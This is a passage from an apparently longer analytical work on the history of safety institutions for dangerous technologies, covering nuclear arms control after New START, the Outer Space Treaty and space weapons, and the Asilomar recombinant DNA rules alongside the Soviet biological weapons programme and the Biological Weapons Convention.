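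Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Reactor safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The new regulator had no authority over the weapons plants, which continued to oversee their own safety. In 1988 Congress created a safety board for these plants, but the board can only make recommendations. The next year federal agents raided one of the plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over environmental crimes. Civilian reactors and weapons plants had begun under the same law and the same agency, but only the reactors got an independent regulator with the power to shut them down, and that took 20 years.

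### Since New START expired

From the 1970s the two superpowers also limited their own arsenals, through treaties that eventually allowed each to inspect the other's missile bases. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The last of these treaties, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

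President Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, reports that President Trump rejected the offer and that his administration called instead for a new agreement that includes China. As of December 2026, no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China. Including China makes some sense because its arsenal is growing, but the administration gave up limits that the United States and Russia could have kept immediately in order to seek one that China had not agreed to discuss.

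The Non-Proliferation Treaty is in better shape, though its members agree on little. Their review conference in May 2026 ended without a joint document, as the previous two had. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional dispute, over Iran. Interviewed for the newspaper Kommersant in *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»* (Chernenko, 2026), the head of Russia's delegation blamed Israel and the United States. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written in November, describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, so it remains in force despite the failed conference, as does the duty to accept safeguards. New START, by contrast, had an expiry date and depended on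 two rivals wanting its limits at the same time.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Shenzhen declaration sets no limit and creates no body, so it does not count as a safety institution.

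## Outer space and the treaty written before weapons were placed in orbit

People who want early rules for a technology often cite space as the case where diplomats acted in time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, and there is no evidence that any state has put one there. MIT Media Lab's *Two Nations, a Horrible Accident* gives the usual account, in which the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed diplomats at the United Nations, who looked for a way to "preemptively contain the two rivals" and agreed on a treaty "before it was too late". The dates only partly support this account, because although governments finished the treaty before anyone stationed a bomb in orbit, space had by then been a security matter for more than ten years.

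### Military rockets first, then a committee

The US Air Force issued a requirement for a spy satellite in 1955 and hired Lockheed to build it the next year. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a Soviet intercontinental missile that had first flown successfully six weeks earlier. After Sputnik, the two countries competed openly. In early 1958 the Pentagon gave all American military space projects to a new agency, ARPA, and that autumn a civilian agency, NASA, began work on the rest, while the Soviet programme had no civilian branch.

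The UN General Assembly created a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in December 1958, when space already showed all three markers of a security matter. The Soviet Union boycotted the committee because it had a Western majority. The Assembly set up a permanent committee a year later, but that committee did not meet until late 1961.

Lawyers at the time disagreed about when to write rules, much as Collingridge later described. In *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, Buono (2025) describes two camps. One wanted rules early because it thought governments had failed to control the atomic bomb when the law fell behind the technology. The other wanted to "make haste slowly". A senior Navy lawyer compared writing space law in 1957 to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars perform. The State Department's counsel added that waiting had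 already produced a useful rule. Sputnik had flown over many countries without permission and none had objected, so satellites seemed free to fly over any country, which suited the US government because it was building spy satellites.

The best example of an early agreement is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed in December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, and freezes the territorial claims of seven signatories. The main parties may send observers to any station at any time, and governments have used this right since the 1960s. The Soviet Union, which had refused inspectors at home throughout the nuclear talks, accepted them in Antarctica, where it had almost nothing to hide. The treaty has lasted 67 years, but nobody had much military use for the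 continent, so its record is weak evidence of whether early rules survive when states want to break them.

### Nine nuclear explosions in space

The superpowers exploded nuclear weapons in space before they agreed to keep them out. Buono counts five American tests and four Soviet ones between 1958 and 1962. The first three, a secret American series called Argus, took place in August and September 1958. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos had suggested that electrons from a nuclear explosion would be trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and form a shell of radiation that might disable incoming missiles. The tests confirmed that the electrons were trapped. The *New York Times* knew about Argus before the first test but held the story until March 1959, partly at ARPA's request. Astronomers who thought the experiment reckless could object only after it was over.

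On 9 July 1962, the United States set off a much larger explosion, Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb detonated about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It knocked out streetlights and set off burglar alarms on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, some 1,400 kilometres away. Electrons from the explosion spread around the planet and damaged the solar cells of at least six satellites, including Britain's first, a Soviet one, and the American communications satellite Telstar, which was launched the day after the explosion. Scientists at a NASA meeting estimated that a billion electrons a second would strike each square centimetre of a satellite in the thickest part of the new radiation belt.

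President Kennedy had promised to land people on the Moon, and within a month he was asking officials which of the remaining tests they could drop. In *The Politics of Space Security*, Moltz (2026) argues that this kind of learning was central to the history, because the superpowers gained a shared reason for restraint as they discovered what radiation and debris did to space. He traces the first space agreements between the two rivals to Starfish Prime. This explains the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in space better than the ban on stationing weapons there, since an unexploded bomb in orbit damages nothing. Still, it fits the argument for acting late, because the superpowers stopped testing in space after they had seen the harm, including harm to their own satellites.

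### From a resolution to a treaty

In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. A committee of American officials advised Kennedy to oppose it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration might be enough, with each side using its own satellites and radars to watch the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that such a ban would hamper American programmes, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and give the Soviets time to build an orbital weapon in secret. The CIA feared that Moscow would try to add a ban on spy satellites.

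Kennedy overruled them, but when American officials approached the Soviets in October 1962, in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviets replied that the United States would first have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia. A year later, the Soviets had useful spy satellites of their own and had dropped their claim that such satellites were illegal. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), once the American official Raymond Garthoff had made clear that the United States would no longer insist on inspection, Foreign Minister Gromyko quickly proposed a joint declaration.

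The General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions that autumn. Resolution 1884, of 17 October 1963, called on states not to put nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies. The second, of 13 December, was a declaration of legal principles. Under it, no state could own the Moon or any part of space, and states were responsible for damage their spacecraft caused.

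The race to the Moon led the United States and the Soviet Union to turn these principles into a treaty. In February 1966 a Soviet craft made the first soft landing there, and American officials wanted to settle the law before astronauts arrived. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May. Both sides submitted drafts on 16 June, and the chief American negotiator later recalled that they already agreed on about 80% of the treaty.

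Inspection was again the hardest question. The Americans wanted "full access at all times" to installations on the Moon, much as in Antarctica, while the Soviets wanted visits only "on a basis of reciprocity". The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting a satellite-tracking station for one party do the same for all, which many governments rejected. The Soviets eventually dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice. The three sponsoring governments, in Washington, Moscow and London, opened the treaty for signature on 27 January 1967, and it took effect that October. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), who criticize the treaty as mainly the work of the superpowers and their allies, count 118 member states.

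### What Article IV bans and what it leaves out

The treaty's limits on weapons are in Article IV. Its first paragraph forbids states to put any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth. States also may not put these weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or keep them anywhere else in space, such as in orbit around the Sun. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but the term usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

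The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States must use them "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and may not build military bases or fortifications there, test weapons of any kind, or hold military manoeuvres. They may send soldiers to do scientific work and may bring any equipment needed for peaceful exploration.

| | Open space, including orbits around the Earth | The Moon and other celestial bodies |
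|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Stationing banned | Stationing and testing banned |
| Conventional weapons | Allowed | Testing banned |
| Military bases and manoeuvres | Allowed | Banned |
| Spy satellites | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Missiles that pass through on the way to a target | Allowed | Not relevant |
| Anti-satellite weapons without a nuclear warhead | Allowed | Testing banned |
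| Right to check what others are doing | None | Visits to installations, with notice and on a reciprocal basis |

The strict rules in the right-hand column applied to places where no one had yet set foot in 1967. All military activity in space was taking place in the region covered by the left-hand column, where the treaty bans only one thing. India's delegation called the draft's failure to cover conventional weapons "disastrous", and Mongolia warned that the superpowers were leaving a loophole for future weapons. Some analysts argue that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes should rule out all weapons in space, but no major space power acts as though they do.

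An anti-satellite missile launched from the ground was legal even with a nuclear warhead, because the missile never enters orbit. By 1964 the United States had such missiles ready on Pacific islands. Kennedy had given one of the programmes top priority in August 1963, two months before the UN resolution.

### Whether the treaty stopped anything

Admirers of the treaty think it prevented a new branch of the arms race while this was still easy to do. The historian Hal Brands counts it as part of a successful effort by the Johnson administration that made the larger treaties of the following years possible. Sceptics think the superpowers gave up only what they did not want. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space, and the political scientist Everett Dolman sees it as a manoeuvre that bought the United States time.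 Buono, who sets out both views, thinks each is incomplete.

The sceptics describe the treaty's contents more accurately, since it left legal nearly everything that either side was already using or building. They are also right that a bomb in orbit is a poor weapon. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the planet turns 22.5 degrees beneath it, or about 2,500 kilometres at the equator, so the bomb cannot reach any particular target for most of the day. A missile in a silo can hit the same target within about half an hour of an order, costs less, and is more accurate. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force even to consider orbital bombing in its plans. At the Senate hearings in 1967, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assured senators that the treaty would not stop American military work in space and would probably increase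 it, because someone had to watch for violations.

Air Force generals did want weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union began three programmes for missiles that would travel through orbit. Each side also feared that the other would act first. In a speech in September 1962, the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, called orbital bombs "just not a rational military strategy" and argued that an American programme would push the Soviets towards building them more than anything else. This resembles the trust dilemma described earlier, in which each side prefers restraint so long as it expects restraint from the other. A promise of restraint can then be valuable even if it requires each side to give up little.

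It also made the ban acceptable despite the lack of inspections. Cyrus Vance, who had succeeded Gilpatric, conceded to the Senate that the Soviets could orbit a few bombs without American knowledge, but said that so few would not threaten the United States. Verification had to detect only a large deployment, which satellites and radars could do. The Baruch Plan had needed much stricter inspection, because even a handful of hidden atomic bombs would have mattered a great deal in 1946.

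Space therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim, that safety institutions must exist before a technology becomes a security matter. Two rivals wrote a binding rule in the middle of a race. They managed it because they acted early in another sense, before either had deployed the weapon they banned. They did not ban the anti-satellite missiles and spy satellites they already had.

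### The missile that flew most of an orbit

On 25 January 1967, two days before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union pushed the limits of Article IV with the first fully successful test of a weapon that American officials called the fractional orbital bombardment system. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,000 kilometres or more and falls on its target. The Soviet missile instead entered an orbit as low as 200 kilometres and used a braking rocket to bring its warhead down before completing a full circle. It could approach the United States from the south, where the country had no early-warning radars.

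Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced the tests in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said they did not violate it, because the weapon did not complete an orbit and the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. Article IV forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit and does not say the weapon must complete one, so their reading was at least as natural as McNamara's. Staff at the National Security Council preferred to treat the system as a kind of intercontinental missile, partly because accusations they could not prove would weaken the treaty.

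The treaty survived, but within weeks the country that might have enforced its most important rule had narrowed that rule. The Soviet Union put 18 of the missiles into service in 1969 and retired them by 1983. A Russian military report from 1991 attributed the programme's decline to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which left little reason to build missiles that could evade one. International law played no part. The SALT II agreement of 1979 banned fractional orbital missiles by name, and both superpowers observed it for several years although it never formally took effect. The rivals thus closed the legal gap more than twenty years into the space race, when the weapon had lost most of its value.

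In 2021 China tested a similar system, this time with a manoeuvring glider that could carry a nuclear warhead. The test revived the dispute over whether such a weapon breaks the treaty, according to an essay in The Space Review. The Soviet Union had lost its motive for building such weapons, but improved American missile defences have given China that motive.

### Debris, and an alleged bomb in orbit

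On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, at an altitude of about 860 kilometres. The collision produced more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, the most from any single event, and many are still in orbit because there is almost no air at that height to slow them. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite at about 480 kilometres, producing more than 1,500 trackable pieces and sending the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their return capsules. Most of the debris from that test fell back to Earth within a few years. The United States destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, and India destroyed one in 2019.

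None of these tests violated Article IV. Another article requires a state to consult others before an activity it has reason to believe would cause harmful interference, but neither China nor Russia did. In April 2022, after the Russian test, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind, and more than thirty countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed. The promises are voluntary, and states that make them may keep the weapons.

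A more direct threat to the treaty emerged in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit. They later specified that it would carry a nuclear device. Russia denied it. In April the United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council that repeated the ban in Article IV almost word for word. According to *Let Those Without Sin Cast the First Stone*, an analysis on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, Russia and China first proposed an amendment to ban all weapons in space, but it failed. Russia then vetoed the resolution, calling it redundant and politically motivated, and China abstained.

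Russia is still bound by the treaty despite its veto. It would break the treaty by placing such a weapon in orbit, but not by building one on the ground. No other state has a right to inspect a satellite before or after launch, so evidence of a violation would have to come from intelligence agencies, which seldom publish it. Vance's reassurance also no longer holds. He had in mind bombs aimed at cities, where a few more would have made little difference, but a single bomb could be enough against satellites. Starfish Prime damaged a large share of the few satellites then in orbit, and Moltz puts the number of active satellites today at more than 12,000. If the allegation is true, this is the first known case of a member wanting a weapon that the treaty clearly bans, and so the first hard test of the ban.

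### Interceptors in orbit

The weapons most likely to reach orbit next are American, and the Outer Space Treaty permits them. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the system's most contentious part, satellites that would ram missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. The satellites would carry no nuclear warheads, so Article IV of the treaty does not apply.

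In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union did promise not to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defences. The two rivals were well into the nuclear race by then, and the weapon had serious supporters in both countries. The treaty held for thirty years, despite a determined American effort in the 1980s to find a way around it, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It restricted space-based missile defence more than the earlier Outer Space Treaty, which was open to all countries, though it let either party leave on six months' notice.

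With the legal barrier gone, the main obstacle is the same orbital motion that made bombs in orbit unattractive. If an interceptor can reach a rising missile within about 700 kilometres, it covers about one part in 330 of the Earth's surface at any moment. With interceptors spread evenly, about 330 must be in orbit for one to be in range of a given launch site, and more than 3,000 to meet ten missiles fired together. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, reports the same order of magnitude. For each missile an opponent adds, the defender must add hundreds of interceptors.

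Funding and testing have continued anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Congress provided $5.6 billion for the interceptors in 2025. Twelve contractors had passed the first ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due in 2027. The general in charge puts the cost of the whole programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would meet every requirement in the president's order, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the office's analysts. Congress may slow the programme for its own reasons. Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Republican-led committee made deep cuts to that year's request and complained that the administration's way of funding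 the programme put its success at risk.

China and Russia have long wanted a treaty against placing any weapon in space. Western governments object that the Chinese and Russian draft would leave out missiles launched from the ground, such as those tested in 2007 and 2021, and that nobody could verify it, because a satellite that can approach and repair another can also ram it. They prefer rules about behaviour, such as a ban on destructive tests. A UN working group took up the dispute in April 2025, and Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* reports that its first session got stuck on procedure.

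The second year of talks ended in Geneva with little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), amid reports of a possible new Chinese space weapon. The same week, Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported that senior American defence officials had acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists four more five-day sessions, two in 2027 and two in 2028. The first interceptors may fly before the group submits the recommendations required by its mandate.

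## Recombinant DNA at Asilomar and the weapons programme it did not reach

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Cells that carry it, often bacteria, copy it as they multiply and may produce the protein it encodes. Drug companies now make human insulin this way.

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA techniques began writing safety rules for them almost immediately, before the techniques had any practical use. People who want early rules for a technology often cite the biologists' conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The Soviet government had already decided to use recombinant DNA in a secret weapons programme, but almost no one at the conference knew of any military interest in it.

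### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973, scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, heard that they would soon be able to join DNA from almost any two sources. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll, who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a study committee. A much narrower majority voted to publish the letter.

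The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. In 1971 he had postponed an experiment after colleagues objected that it would put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In April 1974 he met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They decided that some experiments should stop while the study went on.

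*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it called for an international conference. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the invention of the technique.

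Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* noted that scientists had tried nothing like it since 1939, when Szilard and his friends asked physicists not to publish their work on fission. Berg was better placed than Szilard because the Academy backed him and the leading experimenters had signed. Everyone was also to stop at once, for a matter of months, so nobody would lose a discovery to a rival by complying.

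The moratorium also largely enforced itself, because biologists gain little from experiments they keep secret, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation. Berg's group therefore needed no inspectors, but this incentive only restrains people who want to publish.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from many countries met from 24 to 27 February 1975, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. One of the four non-scientists who took part recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their job was to warn the scientists how harshly society would react if a dangerous organism escaped. The scientists disagreed about the size of the risk, and Watson now wanted to drop the moratorium he had helped start. But on the last morning they approved a draft the organizers had written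 overnight, with only a handful opposed.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* allowed most of the work to go ahead, on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | The normal practice of a clinical laboratory, such as laboratory coats and no eating |
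| Low | The result is new but unlikely to be more harmful than the original organism | Access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The result might well cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Air pressure below that outside, and weakened host organisms |
| High | The harm could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all waste, and weakened hosts that have passed rigorous tests |

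The weakened hosts were the most original part of the scheme. Laboratories would use bacteria altered so that they could barely multiply outside the lab, and any that escaped would probably die. The organizers expected this to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude", and participants agreed to share the new strains freely. The participants also put off a few kinds of experiment because they thought no existing laboratory was safe enough for that work.

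The organizers admitted they were working largely in ignorance. They called their risk ratings interim, made the precautions stricter at first than might later be necessary, and asked for yearly meetings to revise them. The scientists at Asilomar were making decisions that could be corrected, which Collingridge proposed in print five years later as the remedy for his dilemma.

### Rules attached to money

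NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the agency issued guidelines that kept the four levels of physical containment, added three grades of weakened host, and banned some experiments. Each university had to set up its own biosafety committee, while the national committee advised on the rules and on difficult cases. A laboratory in Alabama took much longer to build the first specially weakened strain than anyone at Asilomar had expected, and NIH did not certify it until December 1976.

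The guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money, although other federal agencies also adopted them. They are still "a term and condition of award" (NIH 2026). Companies could ignore them, though many chose to comply. Researchers who depended on grants could lose funding for violations. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without the required approvals, and NIH took away some of his funding.

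Two attempts to give the rules the force of law followed, one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one in Congress. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on the plan the day NIH released its guidelines. The city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on such work while a board of residents studied the question. The board, which included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor, heard experts from both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed with some precautions beyond those NIH required, and the council made this law in February. The ordinance applied to everyone doing the research in the city, whoever paid for it. Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

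Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have put an independent national commission in charge of regulation. Scientific societies lobbied hard against it. They had new evidence from a June meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not be turned into an epidemic germ, even on purpose. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in the autumn, and none of the bills passed.

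NIH then relaxed the guidelines in steps from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory practice. It also added more members of the public to the national committee and required outsiders on the local ones.

No engineered laboratory bacterium has ever started the epidemic that Berg's group feared. It is hard to say how much credit the rules deserve, because the experiments they covered turned out to be much safer than people feared in 1974. But the rules clearly let the research continue under supervision while scientists found this out, and they provided the committees that universities have used ever since for riskier work.

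### What the organizers left out

The summary statement covers accidents and does not mention weapons. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian at the University of Manchester, says the organizers deliberately took biological weapons off the agenda, according to Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*. They also set aside the use of the technique to alter human beings and the question of who would profit from it.

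Berg later defended leaving ethics and weapons off the agenda. The conference had four days and a question it could answer, and he thought arguing about these subjects might have prevented any agreement. Weapons may also have seemed a settled matter because the United States had given up its biological weapons and a treaty banning them had been open for signature since 1972. The treaty took effect a month after the conference.

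Soviet scientists took part at Asilomar. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in return for much more laboratory funding, and those at the conference "played dumb", letting their hosts believe that Soviet science was far behind. Soviet science was in fact behind after decades of government hostility to genetics, and for many biologists the military was the best available source of funds for catching up.

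### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons were a security matter long before anyone could recombine DNA. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s and the American one during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme, apart from research on defence. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that other countries might copy the programme, since biological weapons could give a poor state a cheap way to kill many people.

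The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972, sponsored by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Members promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they have. The ban covers germs and toxins however they are made, so it applied to genetically engineered weapons before anybody could build one.

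The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been hard in any case, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. The treaty judges an activity partly by its purpose, so inspectors would have had to judge intent. Reactors had posed the same problem in 1946, and international ownership was proposed as the solution, but nobody suggested it for vaccine plants.

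Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest account of what the Soviet Union did next, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes an expansion that began just as Moscow signed the Convention and made the programme by far the largest any country has had. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that Soviet leaders chose to build new biological weapons using genetic engineering at about the same time as Nixon decided to give up the American ones.

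The government created the main new organization, Biopreparat, by a secret order of 24 April 1974, the same month that Berg's group met at MIT. Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and some of its institutes did make them. But it also secretly ran research institutes and factories for the armed forces, which had their own laboratories as well. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

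Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed the weapons programme. Ovchinnikov's own field stood to gain, but Soviet officials also had a reason to believe that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, who had helped negotiate the 1963 resolution on weapons in space, later described how American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The reports arrived around early 1973, when Soviet leaders stepped up their own work. Nobody has shown that the deception caused that decision, which had other causes, but Soviet leaders could not have checked the reports by visiting American laboratories.

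### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American specialists were divided. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, for years thought the Soviet account plausible.

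The Convention gave no one the right to inspect a suspected site. When Meselson and his colleagues were finally able to work in the city, in 1992 and 1993, they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the suspected leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory. This evidence had existed since 1979, and an inspector could have collected it in weeks.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments first pressed Moscow in private, and visits to some Biopreparat sites followed in 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia also declared to the United Nations that year that it had inherited an offensive programme. Russian officials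 have since returned to denying that such a programme existed.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to let each other visit suspect sites. They visited a few non-military sites, but Russia would not open its main military laboratories, and the arrangement had broken down by the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

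The lack of inspection also helps those who make false accusations. In testimony to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg said that from 1949 to the late 1980s Moscow repeatedly accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and that all the accusations were fabrications.

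### The inspection plan that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War shocked members of the Convention into trying to add the verification it lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would require states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive routine visits, and accept investigations when another member had grounds for suspicion. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

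In July 2001 the American delegation rejected the protocol. American officials argued that a determined cheat could hide a weapons programme from visiting inspectors, while honest states would expose their defences and their companies' secrets. The first objection had some merit, because Biopreparat's staff had been trained to mislead visitors. The protocol's supporters wanted visits to make cheating more awkward and expensive, and to give accused states a way to clear their names, but did not claim that visits would catch every cheat. At Sverdlovsk, an investigation would have been enough to reveal the cheating.

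The American government also had work of its own to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the government had been running secret defensive projects, some of which critics thought came close to breaking the treaty. Weeks later somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist in the US Army's own defensive programme, though reviewers at the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence for this was not conclusive.

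President George W. Bush's administration offered other measures instead, such as national laws against bioterrorism. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, called them "useful but inadequate". In December the United States asked members to end the negotiators' mandate, and the Convention's review conference broke up. Verification then stayed off the agenda for two decades.

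### What early rules could and could not do

The organizers of Asilomar left weapons out, but this probably made little difference. The scientists influenced laboratories through journals, reputations and grants, none of which constrained a Soviet institute under military orders. If weapons had been on the agenda, the Soviet participants would presumably have condemned them, as their government did in public. Discussing weapons might have led Western biologists to ask harder questions about Sverdlovsk or push sooner for inspections, but this would have been a modest benefit.

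The Convention is a more serious problem for the case for early institutions than the NIH guidelines are. The guidelines came two or three years after the Soviet Union decided to use genetic engineering for weapons, although the people who wrote them had every reason to think they were early. The Convention banned genetically engineered weapons before the first programme to make them existed, but the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, broke it almost at once. The Convention had no inspectors, so a government that signed in bad faith had nothing to fear from it, however early it came.

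The superpowers did keep to the ban on bombs in orbit, which also lacked inspections. But each could have seen a large deployment by the other, whereas a laboratory looks the same from above whatever it makes. Soviet leaders also apparently wanted biological weapons much more than orbital bombs.

The record is far better for civilian laboratories. The guidelines have lasted fifty years, through several revisions and with little legal backing. They lasted partly because they became less strict as the evidence came in, and partly because no rival had a reason to break them. This supports the claim that early institutions help and can endure, but the evidence comes from a field that governments mostly left alone, where the guidelines never had to restrain a project that a state considered vital to its survival.

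### The argument over who should make the rules

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues that Asilomar was political from the start. In her account, NIH had already decided to rely on voluntary controls and the conference served to support that decision, so the organizers had to keep out the larger questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Her *Molecular Politics* compares US and British policy from 1972 to 1982 and follows the struggle between scientists, companies and other groups over who would control the technique. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's lasting legacy was an approach in which scientists govern themselves and win the public's trust, and that the meeting has become almost a myth.

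Several facts support the critics. The people who assessed the danger were mostly those who wanted to do the experiments. NIH both funded and regulated the research, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. When Congress came close to creating an independent regulator, scientists helped block the effort.

Defenders reply that the scientists raised the alarm themselves, even though this set back their own work, when no one else knew enough to do it. The Asilomar participant whose essay the Center for Genetics and Society republished calls the moratorium unprecedented and says "it worked". Berg thought its openness won the public's trust, and that a slower, legislative route might have written the excessive fears of 1975 into law. The Falmouth findings give this some support.

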